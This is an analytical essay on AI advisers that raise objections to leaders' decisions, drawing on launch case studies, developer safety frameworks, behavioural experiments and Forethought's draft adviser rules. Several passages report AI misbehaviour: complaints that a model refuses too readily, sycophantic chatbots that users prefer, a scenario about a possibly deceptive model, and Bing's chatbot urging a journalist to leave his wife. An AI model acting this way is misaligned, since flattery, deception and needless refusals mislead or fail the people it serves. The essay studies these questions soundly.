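Microsoft, by contrast, went ahead in February 2023 and added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had advised it to go more slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. OpenAI wanted to train the model further and worried that it would give inaccurate or unhinged answers, according to a summary of the same report by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer security response centre.

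Microsoft was reportedly warned against putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife, which left him "deeply unsettled" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft quickly limited the length and number of conversations (Neowin, *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*).

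Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that the company spent time building a "safety harness" before releasing its chatbot, and suggested that some problems only appear when the public uses a product. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a chatbot, which a company can restrict within days if problems appear, but it could not have justified launching Challenger, because a failure in flight could not be corrected.

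Microsoft also had a reason to discount the advice. OpenAI was its partner, but ChatGPT competed with Bing for users, so a slower Bing rollout would have suited OpenAI. The chief executive of an AI company could have the same reason to doubt a rival's model if she asked it whether to delay releasing her own.

The release put Microsoft about six weeks ahead of Bard, but by the end of 2023 Bing's share of searches worldwide had risen by less than one percentage point, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter. Searchers rarely change their habits, so a six-week lead might be worth more in a new market. The embarrassment was also brief, so overriding OpenAI's warning seems to have done Microsoft little good or harm.

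### Anthropic and Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented recent case of an AI company holding back a product. During training, early signs suggested the model would be very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company therefore held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The review, which counts as consultation time, found no reason to stop, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

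Further tests showed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's written safety policy did not require this restriction.

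Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company said on 28 May it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models of this class within weeks. Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but passed risky questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. The public had waited nine weeks, 63 times as long as the 24-hour review.

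Anthropic's revenue shows no sign that this restraint did serious commercial damage. The company reports a *run rate*, its revenue over the previous 28 days multiplied by 13 to give a yearly figure. The first three figures below come from Evans (2026) and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Date | Run rate | Access to Mythos-class models |
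|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | None existed |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | Selected partners |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | Selected partners |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Public version with safeguards |

Anthropic's revenue grew by more than half between the April and May figures, while Mythos was restricted. Between May and October it grew by about 11 per cent a month. This is evidence against the idea that nine weeks of restraint would ruin a leading company. It doesn't show that the restriction helped, because customers were buying Anthropic's other models and nobody knows how much they would have spent on Mythos.

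Anthropic also did not fall behind OpenAI in sales during those weeks. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's sales at $30 billion in April, compared with the $25 billion that OpenAI had reported in February. In August, Fortune (2026) reported sales of $47 billion for Anthropic in May and over $40 billion for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts sales before paying the cloud companies that run its models, while OpenAI counts them afterwards.

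Anthropic's growth slowed once the public version was on sale. Revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. In the third, it grew 45% to $16.8 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to factors including concerns about how Fable retains data, disappointing versions of Anthropic's Opus model, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and perhaps the season.

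Safeguards may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September, critics of Fable were complaining about its price, its data sharing and its readiness to refuse. Any customers a company loses through needless refusals are part of the cost of heeding objections. That cost can continue long after the delay ends and is harder to measure.

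The delay cost Anthropic less than it might cost another company, for three reasons. Anthropic had other products to sell. It could keep using the model internally, so the restriction limited sales without stopping research. OpenAI also set similar limits, at first giving only trusted testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, so neither of the two leaders was likely to lose many customers to the other.

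The restriction may even have helped Anthropic's business. It brought the company closer to partners such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco shortly before a planned stock market listing, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell also advertises the company that built it. In August Anthropic said it had no plan to release a stronger internal model, which it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that Anthropic was not slowing development in general.

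### Promises that depend on rivals

AI developers publish safety frameworks describing what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Some of these allow exceptions based on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

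Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its standard, because this would add little to a risk that already existed. This is the case where q, the chance that a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, is high.

Such clauses can let one careless release lower standards across the industry. If four developers each promise to match the safeguards of the least careful competitor, and a fifth releases a model with almost none, all four may do the same. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits this decline but doesn't prevent it. A company under pressure may also be too ready to believe that a competitor's system is dangerous.

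Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that on 24 February 2026, the day it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use, the company removed its commitment to pause. It replaced the commitment with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in certain cases, outside review. Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also argued, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others sprint.

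These changes suggest that Anthropic worries more about having to stop than about the time assessments take. It still examines its models and publishes the results, which is a form of consultation, but it dropped its promise to stop if the results were bad. A company worried about the time would have cut the assessments.

Anthropic made the same distinction in its S-1, the document it filed for its stock market listing. By Mowshowitz's reading, it is willing to host outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to improve AI. It has a reason to stress this, because investors might not buy shares in a company that promised to stop.

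The company still showed restraint after dropping the commitment, restricting Mythos only six weeks later. It kept the right to decide each case for itself, much as a principal does with an adviser. But outsiders, including rivals who might have slowed down in return, can no longer count on its restraint.

### Objections from an AI

The clinicians in Kenya, who followed most red alerts at least partly, offer closer evidence of how people treat an AI's warnings. But re-examining a patient usually takes a few minutes and gives no advantage to a competitor. A chief executive who would have to give up a month's sales might follow far fewer warnings.

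Learning from a business case requires knowing what the AI advised, what the leader did and how it turned out. Companies have little reason to publish such conversations. The gaming executive's exchange with ChatGPT became public because his company ended up in court, and cases that surface through court will mostly be ones that went badly.

### Warnings that leave no trace

When an organisation heeds a human warning, it can also be hard to see what the warning prevented. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, Challenger would probably have flown safely, some might have called the delay a waste of money, and few people would now know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

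The example of the risky launches shows how misleading this is. Suppose that 20 of 200 launches would do harm. The adviser objects to 16 of those 20 and to 18 of the 180 safe ones, and chief executives heed half of its objections.

| | The objection was correct | The objection was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Heeded | 8 launches: no disaster, so little to report | 9 launches: a delay nobody needed |
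| Overridden | 8 launches: disasters, followed by inquiries | 9 launches: all goes well and people forget the warning |

We can't tell from the disasters alone whether leaders should always heed objections. Only 16 of the 34 objections were correct, but a historian who studied only the disasters that followed a warning would find eight warnings, all correct and all overridden. Heeding every objection could still be the best policy, as it was with the payoffs used earlier.

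Managers can wrongly conclude that ignoring a warning is safe. After a damaged seal in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. All six returned safely, so anyone judging by those flights would have thought that overriding the constraint was harmless, and each success made the next waiver easier to grant.

Companies also choose which acts of restraint to announce. Anthropic had good reasons to publicise its decision on Mythos, since it needed software makers to fix flaws in their products and wanted governments to trust it. A company that cancels a product and loses the market to a rival has no such reasons to publicise its decision. Published cases may therefore understate what companies usually lose by heeding a warning.

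The four decisions in this comparison became known because Challenger exploded, a rival's success drew attention to LaMDA, Bing's chatbot alarmed a journalist, and Anthropic issued an announcement. They show that a large organisation can survive a delay of weeks and that overriding a warning can set an organisation back by years, but not how often either happens.

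## Why do people avoid advice that takes no time to get?

When economists offered people useful information at the click of a button, many didn't click. This suggests that leaders may also avoid advisers for reasons other than the time it takes to consult them.

### Leaving the answer hidden

Dana, Weber and Kuang published the best-known of these experiments in 2007. They used a form of the dictator game, in which one player decides what both players are paid. She chooses between A, which pays her $6, and B, which pays her $5. In the basic version, she also sees that the other player will get $1 if she picks A and $5 if she picks B.

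Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that 74 per cent of the deciding players in the 2007 experiment gave up the dollar. In another version, a coin toss decided whether the other player's payments were as above or the other way round, in which case A was best for both players. The deciding player could click a button to find out, or choose without looking. When A did hurt the other player, only 37 per cent picked B. Everyone who hadn't looked took the $6, compared with a quarter of those who had.

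In all, 44 per cent left the information hidden, according to Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*.

Clicking was free and almost instant, but acting on the answer could cost money. Suppose a player would give up the dollar if she knew that doing so would help the other player. There is an even chance that it would, so looking costs her 50 cents on average. She can avoid this cost of heeding by not looking, but the other player then loses $2 on average.

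Larson and Capra repeated the experiment with paper folders instead of a button. Players had to open one folder to see the other person's payments or a different folder to choose without seeing them, so looking took no extra time or effort. Even so, 53 per cent chose not to look. Only 27 people made these decisions across all versions of the game, so the figure is rough, but larger samples give similar results. Grossman and Hua combined the results of 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 per cent) avoided the information, though the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent between studies.

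In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments where participants could choose whether to learn how their actions affected others. Forty per cent avoided the information, even though it was easy to get. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

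These games resemble a decision about a launch that would hurt outsiders but not the company. A chief executive who would feel obliged to heed a warning about such harm can protect her profit by never asking for advice. The games are weaker evidence about warnings of her own losses, which she has a selfish reason to want.

### Do people really want not to know?

Some players may have left the information hidden because they were confused, lazy or not paying attention. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this by paying the share of the player who decided to a third person, so that the player had nothing to gain from ignorance. They also tried payments that never put the two recipients in conflict, and a version in which players could not continue until they said whether they wanted to see the information. The table gives the results from one of their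 online studies.

| What the player decides | Left the information hidden |
|---|---|
| Her own payment and another player's | 65% |
| The payments of two other players | 52% |
| The payments of two others whose interests never conflict | 45% |
| The same, but she must first say whether she wants to look | 20% |

Taking away the player's own gain reduced avoidance by only 13 points. Across four studies, Exley and Kessler attribute at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance to people protecting their self-image. Making players answer the question reduced avoidance the most.

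This is good evidence that many people miss useful information without meaning to. They could already get the information instantly but needed someone to ask whether they wanted it, so the evidence doesn't suggest that they would consult a faster adviser more often.

The stakes were also tiny. Online players gained 10 cents by choosing A, while a chief executive might save a month's sales by not hearing an objection. The estimate of 34 per cent came from students who stood to gain a dollar, so deliberate avoidance may grow with the stakes. But the students may have differed from the online players in other ways.

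### Avoiding criticism of one's own plans

People also avoid information that would help them personally. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) review research on "active avoidance", where people know that information exists but would turn it down even if it were free. In one experiment they describe, 16 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes simplex virus 2, which is sexually transmitted. Only 5 per cent did so for virus 1, which most considered less serious.

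According to the same review, managers often avoid hearing arguments against a decision they have provisionally made. A chief executive asks for such arguments when she tells an adviser to find the flaws in her plan.

When advice takes time or money, it is hard to tell whether people avoid it for that reason. A patient who turns down an expensive medical test may dislike the price or fear the result. Golman and colleagues point out that she can use the price as an excuse, even to herself. A company can use lack of time in the same way. If it skips a 44-minute review, saying it is too slow, and then skips a four-minute check, time was probably not the real reason.

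Avoiding information can be sensible. Golman and colleagues suggest that investors who don't look at their portfolios when prices fall may be less likely to sell in a panic. Similarly, a chief executive who knows she gives in to every objection may do better without an adviser that raises many false alarms.

### When a warning becomes evidence

A leader may also avoid an adviser because its warnings leave a written record. If she overrides an objection to a launch and the launch does harm, a court or a newspaper can use the record to show that she knew of the danger. This risk is a third reason to avoid an adviser, besides the time it takes to consult it and what she would lose by heeding it. The risk falls mainly on people who override a correct objection.

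Krafton, the gaming company that lost in Delaware, had bought the studio behind the game Subnautica. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's first response to Krafton's chief executive was that the bonus would be "difficult to cancel". When he pressed further, it produced a detailed plan for taking over the studio. Zuckerman Spaeder's *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate Marriage* says that he ignored his colleagues' warnings too, and that his conversations with the chatbot became trial exhibits. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* reports that the court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the bonus.

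The colleagues' warnings also came out in court, so a leader who avoids AI still faces this risk. But a chatbot normally keeps a transcript of doubts that a colleague could raise in a corridor without writing them down.

Attorney-client privilege usually protects conversations with a lawyer from disclosure. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work on his defence, and FBI agents seized 31 documents recording the exchanges. In February, the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that prosecutors could read them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to pass users' data to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff added that the ruling might have been different if Heppner had used Claude at his lawyers' direction.

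Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the same reasoning applies to some AI services sold to businesses. Privilege protects only legal advice, so it is even less likely to cover a conversation about whether a product is ready to launch.

Few AI chats have become evidence so far. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases. That is a tiny number given that hundreds of millions of people use the technology every week, though it wouldn't include disputes that ended in private settlements.

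The launch example illustrates how a record could change a leader's decision. Suppose that if the chief executive overrides a correct objection, the record adds $100 million in damages to her $200 million loss.

| Share of objections she heeds | Value of consulting without a record ($ million) | Value with a record ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 0% | −0.1 | −8.1 |

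The record costs her nothing if she always heeds the adviser, but an average of $8 million per launch if she never does, which is about 80 times the cost of the consultation time. Consulting is now worthwhile only if she heeds more than 35 per cent of objections, whereas less than 1 per cent was enough without the record.

Once she has received an objection, the record means she should heed it if the chance that it is correct is above 9 per cent, instead of 12 per cent. A record can therefore make leaders more careful with the objections they receive, but it can also discourage leaders who expect to override objections from asking for advice.

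The law limits how far a leader can protect herself by not knowing. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat somebody who deliberately avoided a fact as if she had known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the person must have believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

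The doctrine of wilful blindness might apply to a chief executive who asked an adviser to approve a launch but withheld worrying test results. It would be harder to apply to one who never asked, because the Supreme Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence.

A record can also protect a company. If its staff fixed the flaws the adviser found, the transcript is evidence that they took care.

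AI advisers may lose one of their attractions if other people could read the transcript. Vereckey, in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, describes experiments by Eric So and two colleagues in which most participants preferred a human adviser when the human and the AI seemed equally competent, but preferred the AI when they had something embarrassing to reveal. Eric So warns that this appeal disappears if people worry that a human will later see what they wrote. A chief executive might tell an AI about a doubt she would hide from her board, but not if the board's lawyers could read it later.

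### What happens to objections people do receive?

People who ask for advice often give it too little weight. In 2000, Yaniv and Kleinberger showed this in experiments where participants answered factual questions, saw someone else's answers and could then change their own. The participants gave their own opinions more weight than the advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the other person's.

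Participants also formed views of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. A few early false alarms might therefore lead a chief executive to keep discounting an adviser long after its accuracy has improved.

People also judge evidence more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which negotiators read the papers of a legal case and predicted the judge's ruling. Those who knew which side they would represent before they read the papers made more biased predictions, and were more likely to end up in a costly deadlock, than those who found out afterwards. Similarly, a chief executive may read an objection less fairly after announcing a launch date than before.

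Hospitals have long used software that shows an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. The doctor can usually override the alert. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. These alerts appear at once, so waiting for advice can't explain why doctors override them.

Many of the overrides are justified. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts shown to clinicians treating outpatients. The clinicians overrode 53 per cent of them, and reviewers judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

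Clinicians ignored good advice about as often as bad advice. They overrode 77 per cent of alerts about patients' allergies and 78 per cent of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers thought that 92 per cent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. Clinicians may have learned from false allergy alerts to dismiss alerts in general, but the figures don't show whether this was the reason.

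The number of alerts matters too. Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and also less likely when more of the reminders were repeats. Each interruption takes only seconds, but there may be dozens in a day, and clinicians learn nothing from a reminder they have already seen.

High override rates aren't inevitable. The clinicians in Kenya followed most red alerts at least partly, though that count includes alerts they partly ignored.

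### Choosing an adviser who agrees

A leader who dislikes objections can also pick an adviser that rarely raises them. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared flattering AI models with less flattering ones. People who consulted a flattering model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

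In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants, Rathje and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

Chatbots that flatter and chatbots that object both reply within seconds, so speed doesn't explain which one users chose. If a chief executive tries two advisers for a week and keeps the one she finds more helpful, she may drop the one that would have caught her mistake. Her preference for flattery might be weaker than the participants', because she would lose money on a bad launch and learn that the flattery was wrong. If the launch happened to go well, she would not find this out.

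### Small delays and hurried decisions

Even short delays can make people use a service less. In 2009, Google reported an experiment in which it slowed its search results by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds for some users. Those users made 0.2 to 0.6 per cent fewer searches.

Inconvenience may also explain some behaviour that looks like fear. In a survey described by Golman and colleagues, 18 per cent of people who had taken an HIV test never went back for the result. Only 23 per cent of those said they stayed away because they were afraid. Some of the others may not have wanted to make a second trip.

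Being in a hurry has a much bigger effect. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022), in *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, gave 212 students a choice between €8 and €5 for themselves. The other player would get €2 or €5, and students could click to find out which. Some students had unlimited time, while others had eight seconds and paid a €1 fine if they took longer.

| | Unlimited time | Eight seconds |
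|---|---|---|
| Looked at the other player's payments | 58% | 26% |
| Took the €8 | 66% | 87% |

The time limit made little difference when the other player's payments were visible from the start. In that version, 53 per cent took the €8 with unlimited time and 59 per cent with a five-second limit, a difference that could easily be chance. Being rushed apparently stopped the students from finding out whether they would hurt the other player, rather than making them more selfish.

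Students under the time limit usually had time to look, since those who clicked typically did so after about two seconds and then needed another three or four to choose. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse first suspected that the deadline gave people an excuse for ignorance. To check, they ran a version in which players could see the other person's payments but had to click to see their own. The share who looked still fell under the limit, from 67 to 29 per cent, although players didn't need an excuse for not knowing their own payments. They concluded that people in a hurry avoid information that might force them to resolve a conflict between their own interests and someone else's.

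So the competitive objection is partly right about time. A chief executive who feels rushed may skip a four-minute check because she doesn't want to spend the afternoon deciding what to do about the answer. A faster model wouldn't make that decision any quicker. Rivalry could make leaders feel rushed enough to skip the check even where a few hours make no difference to who wins. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since 42 per cent of the students with unlimited time didn't look either.

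No published experiment appears to have varied an AI adviser's speed separately from how unwelcome its advice is. Researchers could randomly assign each participant an adviser that is either fast or slow and that either usually approves people's plans or often objects to them, then count how many participants consult it again. If waiting is the main obstacle, more people should return to the fast adviser that often objects than to the slow one that usually approves.

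## How should an adviser object so that following it costs less?

A faster AI adviser helps when a slower one would answer too late, but its speed can't shorten a delay that it recommends. To reduce what users lose by heeding its objections, designers have to change when it objects and what alternatives it proposes.

### Sorting decisions before they arrive

The right moment to consult an adviser depends on how long the principal has and whether she can undo the step.

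| Time available | If she can undo the step | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Act under rules agreed in advance and review afterwards | Act only within limits agreed in advance |
| Minutes or hours | Act and consult at the same time | Get a quick check before committing |
| Days or longer | Consult alongside the work | Get a thorough review before committing, then a quick check of any late information |

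In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) list caution about irreversible decisions among the ways AI advice could matter. They also want an adviser to point out when a choice would destroy "option value", the benefit of being able to choose later.

Sometimes an adviser can make a decision easier to undo. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an executive is about to meet four teams that all want more computing power for the next three months, and says there is no time for a long process. In the suggested answer, the adviser accepts this, recommends an allocation, and proposes telling the teams that the company should rethink how it makes such decisions. The adviser could also suggest fixing the allocation for one month instead of three, so that a mistake would be easier to correct.

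A principal who has time may do better to form her own view before asking the AI. In the experiment reported in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants read documents, made a decision and wrote an essay defending it. Given enough time, those who got access to an AI only near the end showed less bias towards their own side than those who had no AI. Some seem to have used it as a final check for overlooked arguments. When time was short, people with late access added an average of only 0.68 arguments while they had it, so the help probably came too late. A chief executive with a week could draft her plan first, but one with an hour should ask at the start.

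### How likely must the harm be?

An adviser needs a rule for when a risk is large enough to justify holding back. Let p now be the chance of harm in the light of everything the adviser has found. If the chief executive launches, she can expect (1 − p)G − pL. If she holds back, she gets the fallback, b, whether or not the launch would have done harm. Holding back is better when

b > (1 − p)G − pL,

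which rearranges to

p > (G − b)/(G + L).

With G = 50, L = 200 and b = 20, this gives the 12 per cent threshold used earlier.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For the launch, B is the 220 saved by a correct objection and H is the 30 lost to a false alarm, so the threshold is again 12 per cent.

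The threshold moves a long way when the circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Hold back if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| The original example | 12% |
| She can withdraw the model quickly, so L = 20 | 43% |
| Rivals take customers while she waits, so b = −50 | 40% |
| A better fallback is available, so b = 40 | 4% |

An adviser that always objected at 12 per cent would hold up many reversible launches for no good reason. It would also stay silent about some smaller risks that the person it advises could easily avoid.

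The adviser should state its estimate of the chance of harm as well as its recommendation, because the principal may know things about her own costs that it doesn't. *GenCast*, a paper on weather forecasting, similarly measures the value of its forecasts to users ranging from those who act on a small chance of bad weather to those who wait until it is nearly certain. If one chief executive would call off a launch at a 12 per cent chance of serious harm and another only at 43 per cent, both can use an estimate of 20 per cent, but "Don't launch" would mislead the second.

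Even well-founded comments can become a burden if there are too many. *When not to help* (2025) models users who stop paying attention to an AI, or switch it off, because it advises them too often. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "guardian angel", an AI that watches for actions its user may regret. It can do nothing, show a subtle cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. The chief executive's adviser could mention a 7 per cent risk in one line of its report and save the word "wait" for risks above her threshold.

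### Offering a better fallback

Telling a company to "wait 30 days" costs it more than necessary if it could do something useful in the meantime. Suppose it can release the model to a few trusted customers while staff check for the flaw, and so earn back 20 of the 30 it would have lost. The fallback is then worth 40 instead of 20, so a false alarm costs 10 instead of 30, and the threshold for holding back falls to 4 per cent.

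If the chief executive would not have thought of the limited release herself, consulting the adviser is now worth $18.2 million instead of $14.8 million. If she had already thought of it, she should choose it even before consulting the adviser, because the 10 per cent chance of harm is above the 4 per cent threshold. The adviser would then be useful mainly for telling her when she could safely launch to everyone.

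A limited release may carry its own risk. Suppose a flawed model would leave her with −20 even if only the trusted customers had it. The best action then depends on how likely the flaw is.

| Chance of harm | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Launch to everyone today |
| 5% to 33% | Release to trusted customers |
| Above 33% | Wait 30 days |

The adviser's objections in the example are correct 47 per cent of the time. At that rate, waiting is worth 20 and the limited release about 12, so an adviser that always proposed the less disruptive option would give bad advice. It should recommend the fallback that suits the size of the risk, even if a less disruptive one is easier to accept.

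Forethought's scenario about a possibly deceptive model shows how an adviser can look for fallbacks. The chief executive describes the choice as pausing or continuing. In Forethought's suggested answer, the adviser proposes the 90-day pause but also publishing the safety team's findings, asking the government for outside input and speaking to the rival chief executives, who may be further from having a similar model than rumoured. The company could do the last three without stopping work, though none of them alone would make the model safer.

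When time is short, an adviser that objects should offer its best fallback and give others only if the principal asks, because long lists of options take time to discuss. Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested an AI that encouraged decision-making groups to discuss every option. They suggest that this may be a poor use of time when a group needs to discard weak options quickly, and that it may have made people feel rushed.

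### Saying whose loss is at stake

The 12 per cent threshold holds only if the company bears the whole $250 million difference between a safe launch and a disaster. If outsiders bear part of it, the chief executive has less reason to hold back.

| Share of the $250 million that the company bears | She gains by holding back if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 25% | 48% |
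| 12% or less | Never |

For everyone taken together, the threshold is still 12 per cent, provided the delay causes outsiders no loss. So if the company bears half the loss and the chance of harm is 20 per cent, launching is good for the company but bad overall. An adviser that only called the launch "too risky" would hide this difference. If the chief executive worked out that the risk to her company was acceptable, she might distrust the adviser's next warning, which could be about the company's own losses.

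Forethought's draft rules have the adviser introduce such a concern with words like "One thing I'll flag separately". In one example, a legislative aide asks which health bills a senator should promote. The adviser answers the political question first, then points out that a bill on pandemic preparedness may not win votes but could matter enormously.

A developer could misuse this freedom to promote its own opinions. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* proposes guarding against this by having AI raise only uncontroversial concerns and by publishing the principles it follows. An adviser could then point out a flood risk in a housing plan but not offer a view on abortion. According to the article, Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives some room for protecting society's interests, while OpenAI's model spec forbids its models to adopt society's benefit as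 an independent goal. The two companies' advisers might therefore treat outsiders' losses differently, although Forethought finds that models don't follow these documents closely.

Connecting the objection to what the principal cares about may also help. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. In 40 per cent of choices, participants preferred to ask the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The other two advisers both recommended the expected decision, and participants chose each about three times in ten. This is more encouraging than the experiments in which people preferred flattering chatbots. But nobody had to follow the advice, and the preference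 weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks.

### What evidence would lift the objection?

An adviser should state what evidence would lead it to withdraw its objection. Suppose the adviser tells the chief executive to wait 30 days and also specifies a test for the suspected misuse that staff can finish in ten. If the model passes, she launches on day ten. If it fails, she uses the remaining 20 days to fix it.

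If the test is reliable, each false alarm delays a launch by 10 days instead of 30. Over 100 launches, the company loses 330 days to objections instead of 510, and the value of consulting rises from $14.8 million to $16.6 million per launch. The company keeps all of the protection, because all the days it saves come from safe launches.

The 90-day pause in Forethought's scenario has a condition of this type. The company resumes work if it can resolve the uncertainty and reconsiders if it can't. But people could disagree on day 90 about what counts as "resolved", and by then the managers will be impatient to start again. A better condition would specify the test, the passing result, who judges it and what happens if the result is unclear. In the suggested answer, the adviser also asks the chief executive what evidence would make her stop even if her rivals didn't, and recommends publishing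 this red line so that others can hold her to it.

Some conditions are impossible to meet. If the adviser told her to wait until staff had proved that the model would never deceive anyone, it would in effect be telling her never to release the model. It should say so openly, so that she weighs the objection against what the company would lose by cancelling the product. A condition can also be too weak, as when the adviser accepts a test that the company can train its model to pass without removing the flaw.

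### Keeping a record

A chief executive can judge an objection better if she knows how often the adviser's earlier ones were right. For each objection, the adviser could record its estimate of the chance of harm, the fallback it proposed, what she did and what staff later found. She could then check whether staff found harm in about half of the cases where the adviser had estimated a 50 per cent chance.

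Even a short record can be informative. Suppose four of the adviser's first ten objections prove correct. If only 12 per cent of its objections were correct in the long run, it would be right four or more times in ten only about 2 per cent of the time. She could therefore be fairly confident that its objections were worth heeding.

At the rate in the example, a company with four launches a year would receive roughly two objections every three years, so collecting ten would take about 15 years. By then it would have replaced the adviser many times. The company can learn faster by including smaller decisions, such as price changes and software updates, though an adviser that is reliable about prices may be less reliable about dangerous misuse. A developer could also combine results from many customers if they agreed to share them.

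The record also has to cover the launches that went ahead, to show what the adviser misses. Keeping such a record has the legal drawback described earlier.

### Forethought's draft rules

Forethought wrote its rules for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Under these rules, an AI should act as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It should ask questions if it doesn't know enough, and give a recommendation if it does and the user wants one. If a decision is unusually important, it may ask whether the user should be making it quickly, alone or with only the facts at hand. If it disagrees, it should state its view and the reason, then move on and help with what the user decides, unless that would break its rules against causing harm.

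In the suggested answer to the pause scenario, the adviser also warns the chief executive that her own judgment may be biased. She says her company has a better safety culture than its rivals, which may be true but is flattering and hard to check. She has also worked towards this model for a long time, so stopping may feel harder than it should. The adviser describes these as biases anyone in her position would face, and suggests involving the board and outside auditors.

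Forethought rated the answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to this scenario "fairly bad", and the answers rarely mentioned such biases. They did somewhat better elsewhere. A couple mentioned the benefits of the pandemic bill, though only in passing. Forethought tested the models in April 2026 or earlier, and models released since may behave differently.

The author calls the conclusions "very tentative" and is far from confident that they strike the right balance between challenging users and annoying them. Before adopting the rules, the author would want to check that the AI challenges users mainly on important decisions and that doing so doesn't make it less helpful with others.

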